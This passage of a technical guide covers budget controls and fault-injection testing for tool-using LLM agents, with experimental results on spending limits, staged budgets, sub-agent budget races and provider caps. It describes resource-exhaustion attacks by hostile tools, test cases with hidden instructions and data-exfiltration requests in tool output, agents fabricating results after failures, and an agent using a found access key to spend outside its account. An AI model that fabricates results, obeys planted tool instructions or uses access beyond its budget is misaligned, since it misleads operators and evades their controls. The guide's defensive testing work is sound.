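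The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent runs would. But Khan also found no overruns in 160 runs that varied more. A four-line Python counter that reserved budget first did just as well as the full software, so an operator doesn't need a special product.

Reserving depends on a good estimate. Khan's default method set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, which can make the host refuse calls it could easily afford. Exact token counts brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. An estimate that is too low is worse, because spending can then exceed the budget. Khan warns that this can happen with reasoning models when the provider bills for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit, so these models may need a separate limit on reasoning.

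A spending alert gives much weaker protection. In a case like the $50,000 accounting incident, much of the money could be gone before anyone responds, so alerts are better suited to costs that rise slowly over days.

### Four limits in the host

A budget stops a run only when the money is gone, but signs of trouble often appear earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined a spending limit with three others, which the host checks before each model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions. These are the moderate settings:

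| What the host limits | The run stops when |
|---|---|
| Input size | One call has more than 20,000 input tokens, or the whole run more than 50,000 |
| Growth | The input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 if that is over three times the first input |
| Tool turns | The agent exceeds five tool turns in a row, three calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Spending | The run has cost more than $0.10 |

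When recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks were replayed, the limits stopped all of them at all three levels of strictness. The growth limit almost always acted first, typically by the second or third turn. Without it, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but by then the cost was 4 to 15 times as high for five of the six attack types.

Replays somewhat overstate how well the limits would work against an attacker who adapts, because recorded attacks don't change in response to a defence. In a separate live test, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

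The growth limit interrupted only two of 1,050 harmless tasks, which averaged about three turns each. The fixed limit of five consecutive turns interrupted all 60 longer legitimate workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth turn. A limit that works well on short tasks can easily make an agent useless for long ones.

Zhang and colleagues then made the turn limit depend on how fast the context was growing. The new turn limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, but the spending limit still stopped seven of them before they finished. The four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. The researchers designed the new turn limit using the same 60 workflows, so it might do worse on others.

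Operators should not copy these thresholds. In the production system with an average tool response of 14,319 tokens, a growth limit of 10,000 would probably stop many ordinary runs after their first tool call. Zhang and colleagues also advise operators to set their own.

### Releasing money as the work progresses

To reduce interruptions from the spending limit, the host can release the budget in stages. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 24 workflows with the model Mistral Small 4, with the other three limits switched off. Each workflow had ten milestones that ordinary code could verify. Both versions started with a budget of $0.10. One kept it fixed, and the other raised it to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. A claim of progress from the model or a tool did not release money.

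| Result | Fixed budget | Staged budget |
|---|---|---|
| Successful workflows | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Workflows that the limit interrupted | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost divided by successes | $0.183 | $0.123 |

The staged budget cost more per run but about a third less per success, because runs under the fixed budget did a lot of work that never led to an answer.

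The staged version could spend up to 60% more, so the comparison doesn't show that the milestones themselves helped. A fixed budget of $0.16 might have done equally well on these harmless tasks. The milestones should matter more under attack, when a tool that prevents all progress could waste about $0.10 instead of $0.16, but this experiment did not include attacks.

Prompt caching also affected the result. The fixed version succeeded in 4 of 12 workflows when it ran first and in 9 of 12 when it ran second, after the provider may have cached some of the text. The staged version succeeded in 11 of 12 in either order. A tight dollar budget can therefore be enough on one day and too small on the next, even if the agent does the same work.

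### A separate budget for each subtask

In *Bounded Autonomy*, published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues divide the run into subtasks, each with its own budget. Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Before the run, the host loads a fixed plan with subtasks such as finding the booking, checking the fare rules and issuing the refund. The agent decides how to carry out each subtask but can't add new ones.
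2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it one budget, based on what similar harmless runs needed. The agent can't get a second budget by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
3. All model and tool calls go through a gateway that keeps the account. It reserves the maximum cost, makes the call, records the actual use and checks the result before passing it on.
4. At the end of the subtask, the host checks the airline's own records. If they confirm that the work is complete, the next subtask can begin, with a short list of facts in place of the old conversation.
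5. If the budget runs out or the agent keeps repeating itself, the host freezes the subtask. It may then try again with a clean context and money from a recovery reserve. The reserve is 10% of the total budget and allows three attempts per run, and nothing refills it.

Without that last restriction, a hostile tool could gain by causing failures, because each failure would release more money.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with the model Qwen3.8-Flash on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of these protections. The table gives average tokens per task without an attack and at the heaviest level of each attack.

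| Condition | Tokens, unprotected → protected | Change | Success, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 → 179,800 | +0.2% | 76% → 76% |
| Very large tool responses | 912,800 → about 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Repeated additions to the context | 274,700 → 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| Induced errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% → 48% |

The defence helped most against very large responses, where it removed about 96% of the extra tokens. Induced errors added only about 39,000 tokens, and the defence removed roughly 29% of those. It is unlikely to save much for an operator whose main problem is tools that time out.

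Against the attack that kept adding text to the context, the defence cut token use by more than a fifth, but the agent also completed about 18 fewer of the 127 tasks. Although the operator's bill fell, the number of tokens per completed task, calculated by dividing token use by the success rate, rose slightly from about 482,000 to 495,000.

A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had a similar reduction of about 74% under the largest responses. But at the heaviest level of induced errors, it completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it, so the improvement from 43% to 48% may not carry over to other models.

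Recovery turned out to be essential. Averaged over all levels of each attack, Qwen's success rates were:

| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated additions to the context | 21% | 58% | 37 |
| Very large tool responses | 23% | 64% | 41 |
| Induced errors | 31% | 55% | 24 |

The runs used between 19% and 39% of their recovery reserves on average, so a small reserve helped a lot. Part of that benefit probably comes from the clean context, which leaves out the attacker's text. An operator who adopted the subtask budgets without the recovery step could easily end up with an agent that completes fewer tasks under attack than an undefended one.

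The guarantee that a run stays within its budget holds only if the attacker cannot alter the host, the gateway, the token counts or the records that the host checks. The agent must also have no other way to reach a model or a tool. For example, a coding agent that finds a provider's access key in a project folder could make calls that never appear in the account.

The system also takes considerable preparation. Someone has to write a plan and completion checks for each type of task, and setting the budgets requires examples of normal runs for each model and subject area. Chen and colleagues used 354 tasks for this. Their attacks had fixed sizes and frequencies, so the results don't show how well the system would work against a tool that adjusts to the budgets.

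### Work that has no clear milestones

Staged budgets may suit only routine tasks. An airline's records show whether a refund was made, but no record shows that an agent is halfway through a literature review or an investigation into why sales fell. The existing evidence doesn't rule out this objection, because Zhang and colleagues used workflows with known answers, and Chen and colleagues used tasks whose results the host could look up.

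The objection doesn't apply to every budget. A fixed total, with part of it reserved before each call, works for any task because it only requires counting tokens or dollars. Deciding when an agent's work justifies a larger budget is harder.

Simple measures of activity are a poor substitute for milestones. A host could release money for each new source the agent reads, but an agent can read a hundred sources without getting closer to an answer, and a hostile search tool can supply new ones forever. Some open-ended jobs have parts that code can check. For example, an agent looking for a bug may first have to write a test that reproduces it, and the host can run that test. Reproducing the bug is only part of the work, though, and finding the cause may take much longer.

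A person can also release the money in instalments. The agent might get $5, write up its findings and wait for approval before getting another $5. This seems reasonable for expensive research, where somebody will read the results anyway. Approving hundreds of small jobs this way would be a nuisance, and an overnight run could sit idle until morning.

The model's own judgement can help if the host uses it only to stop work early. Lin and colleagues found that ending a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in runs that would have failed. Stopping early also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the model sometimes stopped on tasks it could have completed. A hostile tool's output might lead the model to stop, but the tool could usually make the task fail anyway by withholding data. If the model could also approve more spending,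 the tool's output could lead it to do so, and the budget would no longer limit the loss.

For open-ended work, the most dependable arrangement at present is a fixed total budget with optional human approval, although some worthwhile runs will stop too early.

### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

An agent may pass parts of its work to sub-agents, which can spend money at the same time. A common mistake, which recurs in Khan's catalogue of overruns, is to let every sub-agent check a shared budget before any has recorded its spending, so each finds the full amount available.

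Khan reproduced the mistake with three sub-agents that each made one call. Each call cost 0.023 cents but could have cost up to 0.031 cents. Khan compared this approach with using a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money, and with splitting the budget into three equal parts.

| Method | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
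| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three separate parts | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three separate parts | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The shared budget without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, and the other methods never did. With a budget of 60, splitting stopped all the work, because each part of 20 units was too small for a call that might cost 31. A shared budget with a lock makes better use of a small budget, but one overspending or compromised sub-agent can use up the whole budget. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents with a shared budget got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Splitting is probably the better choice when the sub-agents use tools that the operator doesn't fully trust.

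Khan's remedy, typed budgets, builds these rules into the programming language. In Rust, a value can have a single owner, and a program that uses the value after giving it away doesn't compile. The budget type has three main operations. Spending uses up the old budget and returns what remains, splitting replaces one budget with two that add up to the same amount, and merging does the reverse. A developer therefore can't copy a budget by accident or keep spending it after handing it to a sub-agent.

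The typed budget did no better than a correct lock in the experiment. Its advantage is that the faulty version never runs, so safety doesn't depend on the developer remembering the lock. It doesn't make the cost estimates more accurate, and it works only within one running program, so agents on several servers need a shared account. Most of the projects in the catalogue use Python, which has no equivalent check, so a well-tested counter with a lock is the practical choice for them.

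*Concordat* (2026), a system for structured conversations between agents, also subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. One version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent a negative allowance increased the parent's, but the next version fixed this. *Agent libOS* instead charges each use to the sub-agent and to every agent above it, so even a long chain of delegation can't exceed the original limit.

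### Spending caps at model providers

A budget for each run doesn't limit the number of runs, and a fault in the host can disable its own usage tracking. A cap at the model provider covers both cases. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral's *Usage limits*. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* adds that a single access key can have its own limit.

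| Provider | What a customer can cap each month | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The organisation, a project or an access key | A hard limit blocks further requests, while an alert lets them continue |
| Anthropic | The organisation or a workspace | Requests fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit |
| Mistral | A workspace | Requests fail until the next billing period or until someone raises the limit |

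Anthropic also sets its own monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's usage tier, though customers with custom terms have none. OpenAI's hard limits take effect after a short delay, so spending can slightly exceed them.

Older advice about OpenAI's caps can be misleading. When project caps appeared in May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a notice that OpenAI would reject requests above the cap. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a different rule, under which requests continued and the budget only triggered alerts. Customers can now choose either behavior, so it is worth checking that the hard limit is on.

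Because these caps cover a whole month, one faulty run can stop every other agent that shares the cap. If a company caps a project at $3,000 a month, a fault that spends $800 a minute would exhaust the cap in less than four minutes, and the project's other agents would stop working until someone raised it. Giving each important agent its own project or workspace, with its own cap, prevents a fault in one from using up another's budget. Anthropic warns that a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, although the limit for the whole organisation covers them.

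The host also needs to tell spending caps from temporary rate limits, because Anthropic and OpenAI use error 429 for rate limits and for some caps. The host should wait and retry after a rate limit, but after a spending cap every retry fails until access resumes. The more detailed error code distinguishes the two, so the host can stop all runs at once and notify the operator when a cap is reached.

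Companies that want daily or weekly caps for individual developers can run their own gateway. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes one that checks each developer's past spending before a request and adds the new cost after the response. Because it doesn't set aside money for requests in progress, several large requests sent at the same time could all pass the check, even if together they exceed the cap. A group's cap applies to each member separately, so a $500 monthly cap for a team of 50 allows up to $25,000 a month in total.

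If the gateway can't reach its spending records within two seconds, it lets the request through by default. The company can set it to block requests instead, but then a database failure would stop everyone's work.

A model provider's spending cap covers only what that provider bills. The $50,000 in the accounting incident was for cloud services the agent called, so a cap on model usage might have done little to prevent it. An agent with access to paid tools also needs a limit on tool charges, set either in the host or at each service.

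## Testing an agent and watching it in service

An operator can test whether an agent and its limits still work when a tool fails by making one fail on purpose and comparing the results with normal runs. Engineers call this fault injection. Operators should do it on a copy of the agent that can't reach real customers, payments or data.

### A test procedure

1. Set up the isolated copy with test accounts, made-up data and its own access key with a hard spending cap. Reset everything before each run so that one run can't affect the next.
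2. Choose tasks with known answers, preferably ones that ordinary code can check. To test recovery, make sure the agent has another way to reach the answer.
3. Run each task several times without a fault, and record the answers, the costs and the tool responses.
4. Make one tool fail in one ordinary way at a known point, such as the first call to the sales database. With two faults at once, it is hard to tell which one caused the result.
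5. Test both a fault that clears after one call and one that never clears, because the right response differs.
6. Repeat each combination several times and compare the results with the clean runs.

Checking that the fault took effect is also worthwhile. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar and colleagues aimed each fault at a particular tool call, but in 118 of 2,100 runs the agent never made that call. Those runs don't show how the agent handles the fault, so counting them as successes overstates its robustness.

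The fault injector also needs testing. Before collecting data for *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan confirmed that clean runs contained no injected faults, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that altering a response left the underlying data unchanged.

### Why one clean run isn't enough

In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 84.4% of the time for one Claude model, but only 41.7% of the time for three other models. Using a single fault-free run as the reference would therefore have made three of the four faults look more harmful than they were.

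Clean runs also show which problems occur without a fault. In the same study, 23.2% of clean runs ended at the limit of 15 tool calls, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% of runs with a fault. An operator who looked only at the runs with a fault might have blamed the faults every time a run reached the limit.

### Grading answers against known results

Kaynar and colleagues had two language models judge 216 agent runs, and the models agreed more often about the final answers than about the agent's behaviour. When the judges classified the behaviour, for example as a retry loop, a drift from the task or a fabrication, they chose the same category in only 67% of runs. They agreed on 94% when they instead compared each final answer with the known result and marked it correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

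Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For behaviour, κ was 0.58. Observed agreement was 67%, which implies chance agreement of about 21%, since (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.58. For answers, κ was 0.91, with chance agreement of about a third.

A model can therefore be a good grader if it is given the right answer. High agreement between two judges doesn't prove the grades are correct, because both can make the same mistake. A person should still check a sample.

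### How AgentCheck replays a fault

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents an open-source program from July 2026 that automates much of this procedure for agents that use MCP. The program first runs the agent with its real tools and stores every response. It then repeats the task with the stored responses, changing one of them. Any call without a stored response goes to the real tool.

The program comes with 120 test cases, ten for each of 12 fault types:

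- Failed calls: a timeout, a server error, a denied permission or a renamed field.
- Bad data: an outdated value, contradictory values, an answer to a different question or an empty result.
- Hostile content: hidden instructions in a response or a tool description, a false claim, or an instruction to send user data elsewhere.

Fixed rules determine whether the agent passes. After a timeout, for example, it must acknowledge the failure rather than invent a result. The scores therefore measure how agents handle faults more than how many tasks they complete.

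| Agent | Failed calls (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Hostile content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Bad data accounts for nearly all the difference between the top four agents. Four of the five agents use models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

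To test a fix, AgentCheck runs the agent a third time with the same fault and the fix in place. It reports the fix as confirmed if the agent now passes every check it failed before. Mazumder and Lia tried several fixes on the Llama agent. The table shows how many of ten cases the agent passed for four of the faults.

| Fault | No fix | Automatic retry | All fixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
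| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated value | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retrying solved the timeouts but did nothing for outdated data. It also appeared to solve the denied permissions, probably because AgentCheck changes only one response, so the retry reaches a working tool. A real refusal usually stays in force, so an operator who relied on this result might add pointless retries. The test procedure includes permanent faults for this reason. Retrying alone also handled timeouts better than all the fixes together, so the operator should test the exact combination that will go into service.

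A confirmed fix applies to one fault in one case, and Mazumder and Lia warn against treating it as proof that the agent is robust in general. They also advise using the program only with read-only or isolated tools, because the first run makes real calls.

### What to record

For each run, the operator should record:

- whether it ended in success, an honest failure or a fabrication
- input tokens and output tokens, separately
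- cost, including any tool charges and caching discounts
- the number of model calls and tool calls
- elapsed time
- harm to other users, such as slower replies or refused requests

Measuring only the success rate would miss most of the problems in the earlier experiments, where agents often gave the right answer but used far more resources. Harm to other users is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the run that causes it. An operator with a private model server can measure this harm by timing a fixed, harmless task on that server, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

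### Why published amplification factors can't be ranked

The four best-known amplification factors differ both in the resource they count and in the baseline.

| Factor | Resource use under attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 14,293× (Zhang and colleagues) | All input tokens in one run | Input tokens in the first call of that run |
| 658× (Zhou and colleagues) | Average output tokens per query with a hostile tool server | The same average with an ordinary server |
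| 142× (Lee and colleagues) | Average input and output tokens on seven coding problems with hostile tools installed | The same average without those tools |
| 16× (Dong and colleagues) | Median input tokens for attacked requests | Median input tokens for normal requests to the same model |

Suppose a normal run uses 20,000 input tokens, 3,000 of them in the first call, and 5,000 output tokens. Under attack, the first call is the same size, but the whole run uses 600,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The attack's factor is 200× as defined by Zhang and colleagues, 30× by Dong and colleagues, about 25× by Lee and colleagues and 4× by Zhou and colleagues.

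Even within one experiment, the increase depends on which resource is measured. In the case behind the 142× figure, running time rose by only 27.5×. The actual tokens, dollars and seconds used with and without the attack are far more useful to an operator than any of these multipliers.

### Setting alarm thresholds

An alarm threshold should be based on the agent's own normal runs, because costs vary widely even when nothing is wrong. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming tasks four times each. For the same model and task, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. Across tasks, the most expensive used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

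The operator can group normal runs by model and type of task, then set a warning near the top of each group's range and a hard limit well above it. For a new type of task, even one trial run helps. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that an 11-cent run on an unfamiliar coding task cut the typical error in predicting the task's token use under other instructions and reasoning settings from 161% to 36%.

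Setting the warning threshold at the highest cost of any earlier run can still cause many false alarms. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next normal run costs more than any of n earlier ones is about 1/(n + 1). With 50 earlier runs, that is about 2%, or about 20 false alarms a day at 1,000 runs a day.

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the rate is zero either. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zhang and colleagues' growth limit raised no false alarm in its first 210 harmless runs, which still allows a rate of up to

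3 / 210 ≈ 1.4%,

or 14 interrupted runs a day at 1,000 runs a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 runs without a false alarm. The same rule applies to fabrication, where 30 runs without a single case still allow a rate of roughly 10%. It also assumes that the test runs resemble real work, which is often the weaker assumption.

Both false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' full set of 1,050 runs came from unusually short first inputs. A small change to the rule removed them, but the share of an attack that got through before the limit stopped it rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens per call also stopped the attacks without false alarms, but it let 26.1% of an attack through first.

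Most alarms will probably be false, because attacks are likely to be rare. If one run in 10,000 is under attack and the false alarm rate is 0.2%, there are about 20 false alarms for each real attack. The automatic response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as pausing the run and saving its state, except when the run reaches its hard budget.

### Signals worth watching

Content filters flagged hardly any of the resource-heavy runs in earlier tests, so it is better to start with counts of resource use. Each of these counts can also rise without an attack.

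| Signal | Possible problem | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The first input gets longer | A tool's description has grown | Someone enabled more tools |
| Input jumps between calls | A tool returned far too much | The task needs a long document |
| A run makes many more calls | A tool is prolonging the run | The task is hard, or its description is too short |
| The same call gets the same response | The agent is in a loop | The agent is waiting for a slow job |
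| One tool gets many calls in a row | The agent can't recover from a fault | The agent is reading successive pages |
| Cost per finished task rises | Runs waste work or fail more often | The cache expired, or a price changed |
| Searches return fewer records | A tool is dropping data | There is less data that day |
| Other users' replies slow down | One run is filling the server's memory | It is a busy hour |

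Some of these innocent causes have measurable effects. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that input length grows roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, reducing a full task specification to a plain description raised token use by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. A change in how users write requests could therefore look like a mild attack.

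*DeLoop* (2026) defines a repeated step as one where the agent makes the same call with the same arguments as before and gets the same response. Ordinary code can check for this with few false alarms, but agents usually vary the arguments, so the host should also count calls to each tool. A high count alone proves little, since around half of all file views and edits were repeats on the same file in the costlier models that Bai and colleagues tested.

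Resource counts won't reveal a wrong answer if the agent used few resources to produce it. To catch such errors, the operator can run a few of the test tasks with known answers in the isolated copy every day. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% after the model provider changes the model without notice. A daily test would catch a drop that large within days, while customers might take much longer to complain.

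### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a company wants to deploy an agent that answers questions about its sales data. A normal run costs about $0.10, and the budget is $0.50 per run. The company writes 100 questions with known answers and sets the pass marks before testing, so the results can't influence them.

Because an agent's score varies by chance between test runs, Bhardwaj recommends three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The operator calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the result. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the agent needs more runs. For example, an agent that gives 45 correct answers out of 50 scores 90%, but the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive if the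 required rate is 85%.

| Condition | Pass mark | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | At least 85% correct | 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% | Pass |
| The database times out once | At least 85% correct | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% | Pass |
| The database times out every time | At most 5% fabricated | 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% | Pass |
| The database returns half the rows without an error | At most 5% fabricated | 12 of 100 | 7% to 20% | Fail |
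| The tool always reports that more work remains | No run costs more than $0.50 | 0 of 20 over budget | Not needed | Pass |

The last condition tests ordinary code in the host, so even one overrun would be a fault to fix, not chance. The whole test costs about $50. Agents that do longer jobs cost much more to test. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. In his experiments, though, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

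The operator rejects this version because of the half-data result. The developer changes the database tool to report the total number of matching rows, and the operator repeats every condition. The agent still passes the other conditions, and it now fabricates 1 answer in 100 with half the data. The interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the result is inconclusive. The test plan allows only one extension of 100 runs, because an operator who keeps adding runs until the agent passes will sometimes approve a bad agent. The extension brings the total to 2 fabrications in 200 runs, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.6%, and the agent passes.

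The operator approves the agent for read-only use on sales questions, with the $0.50 budget and a warning set just above the cost of the most expensive clean run. Any change to the model, the tools or the standing instructions suspends the approval until the agent passes the test again.
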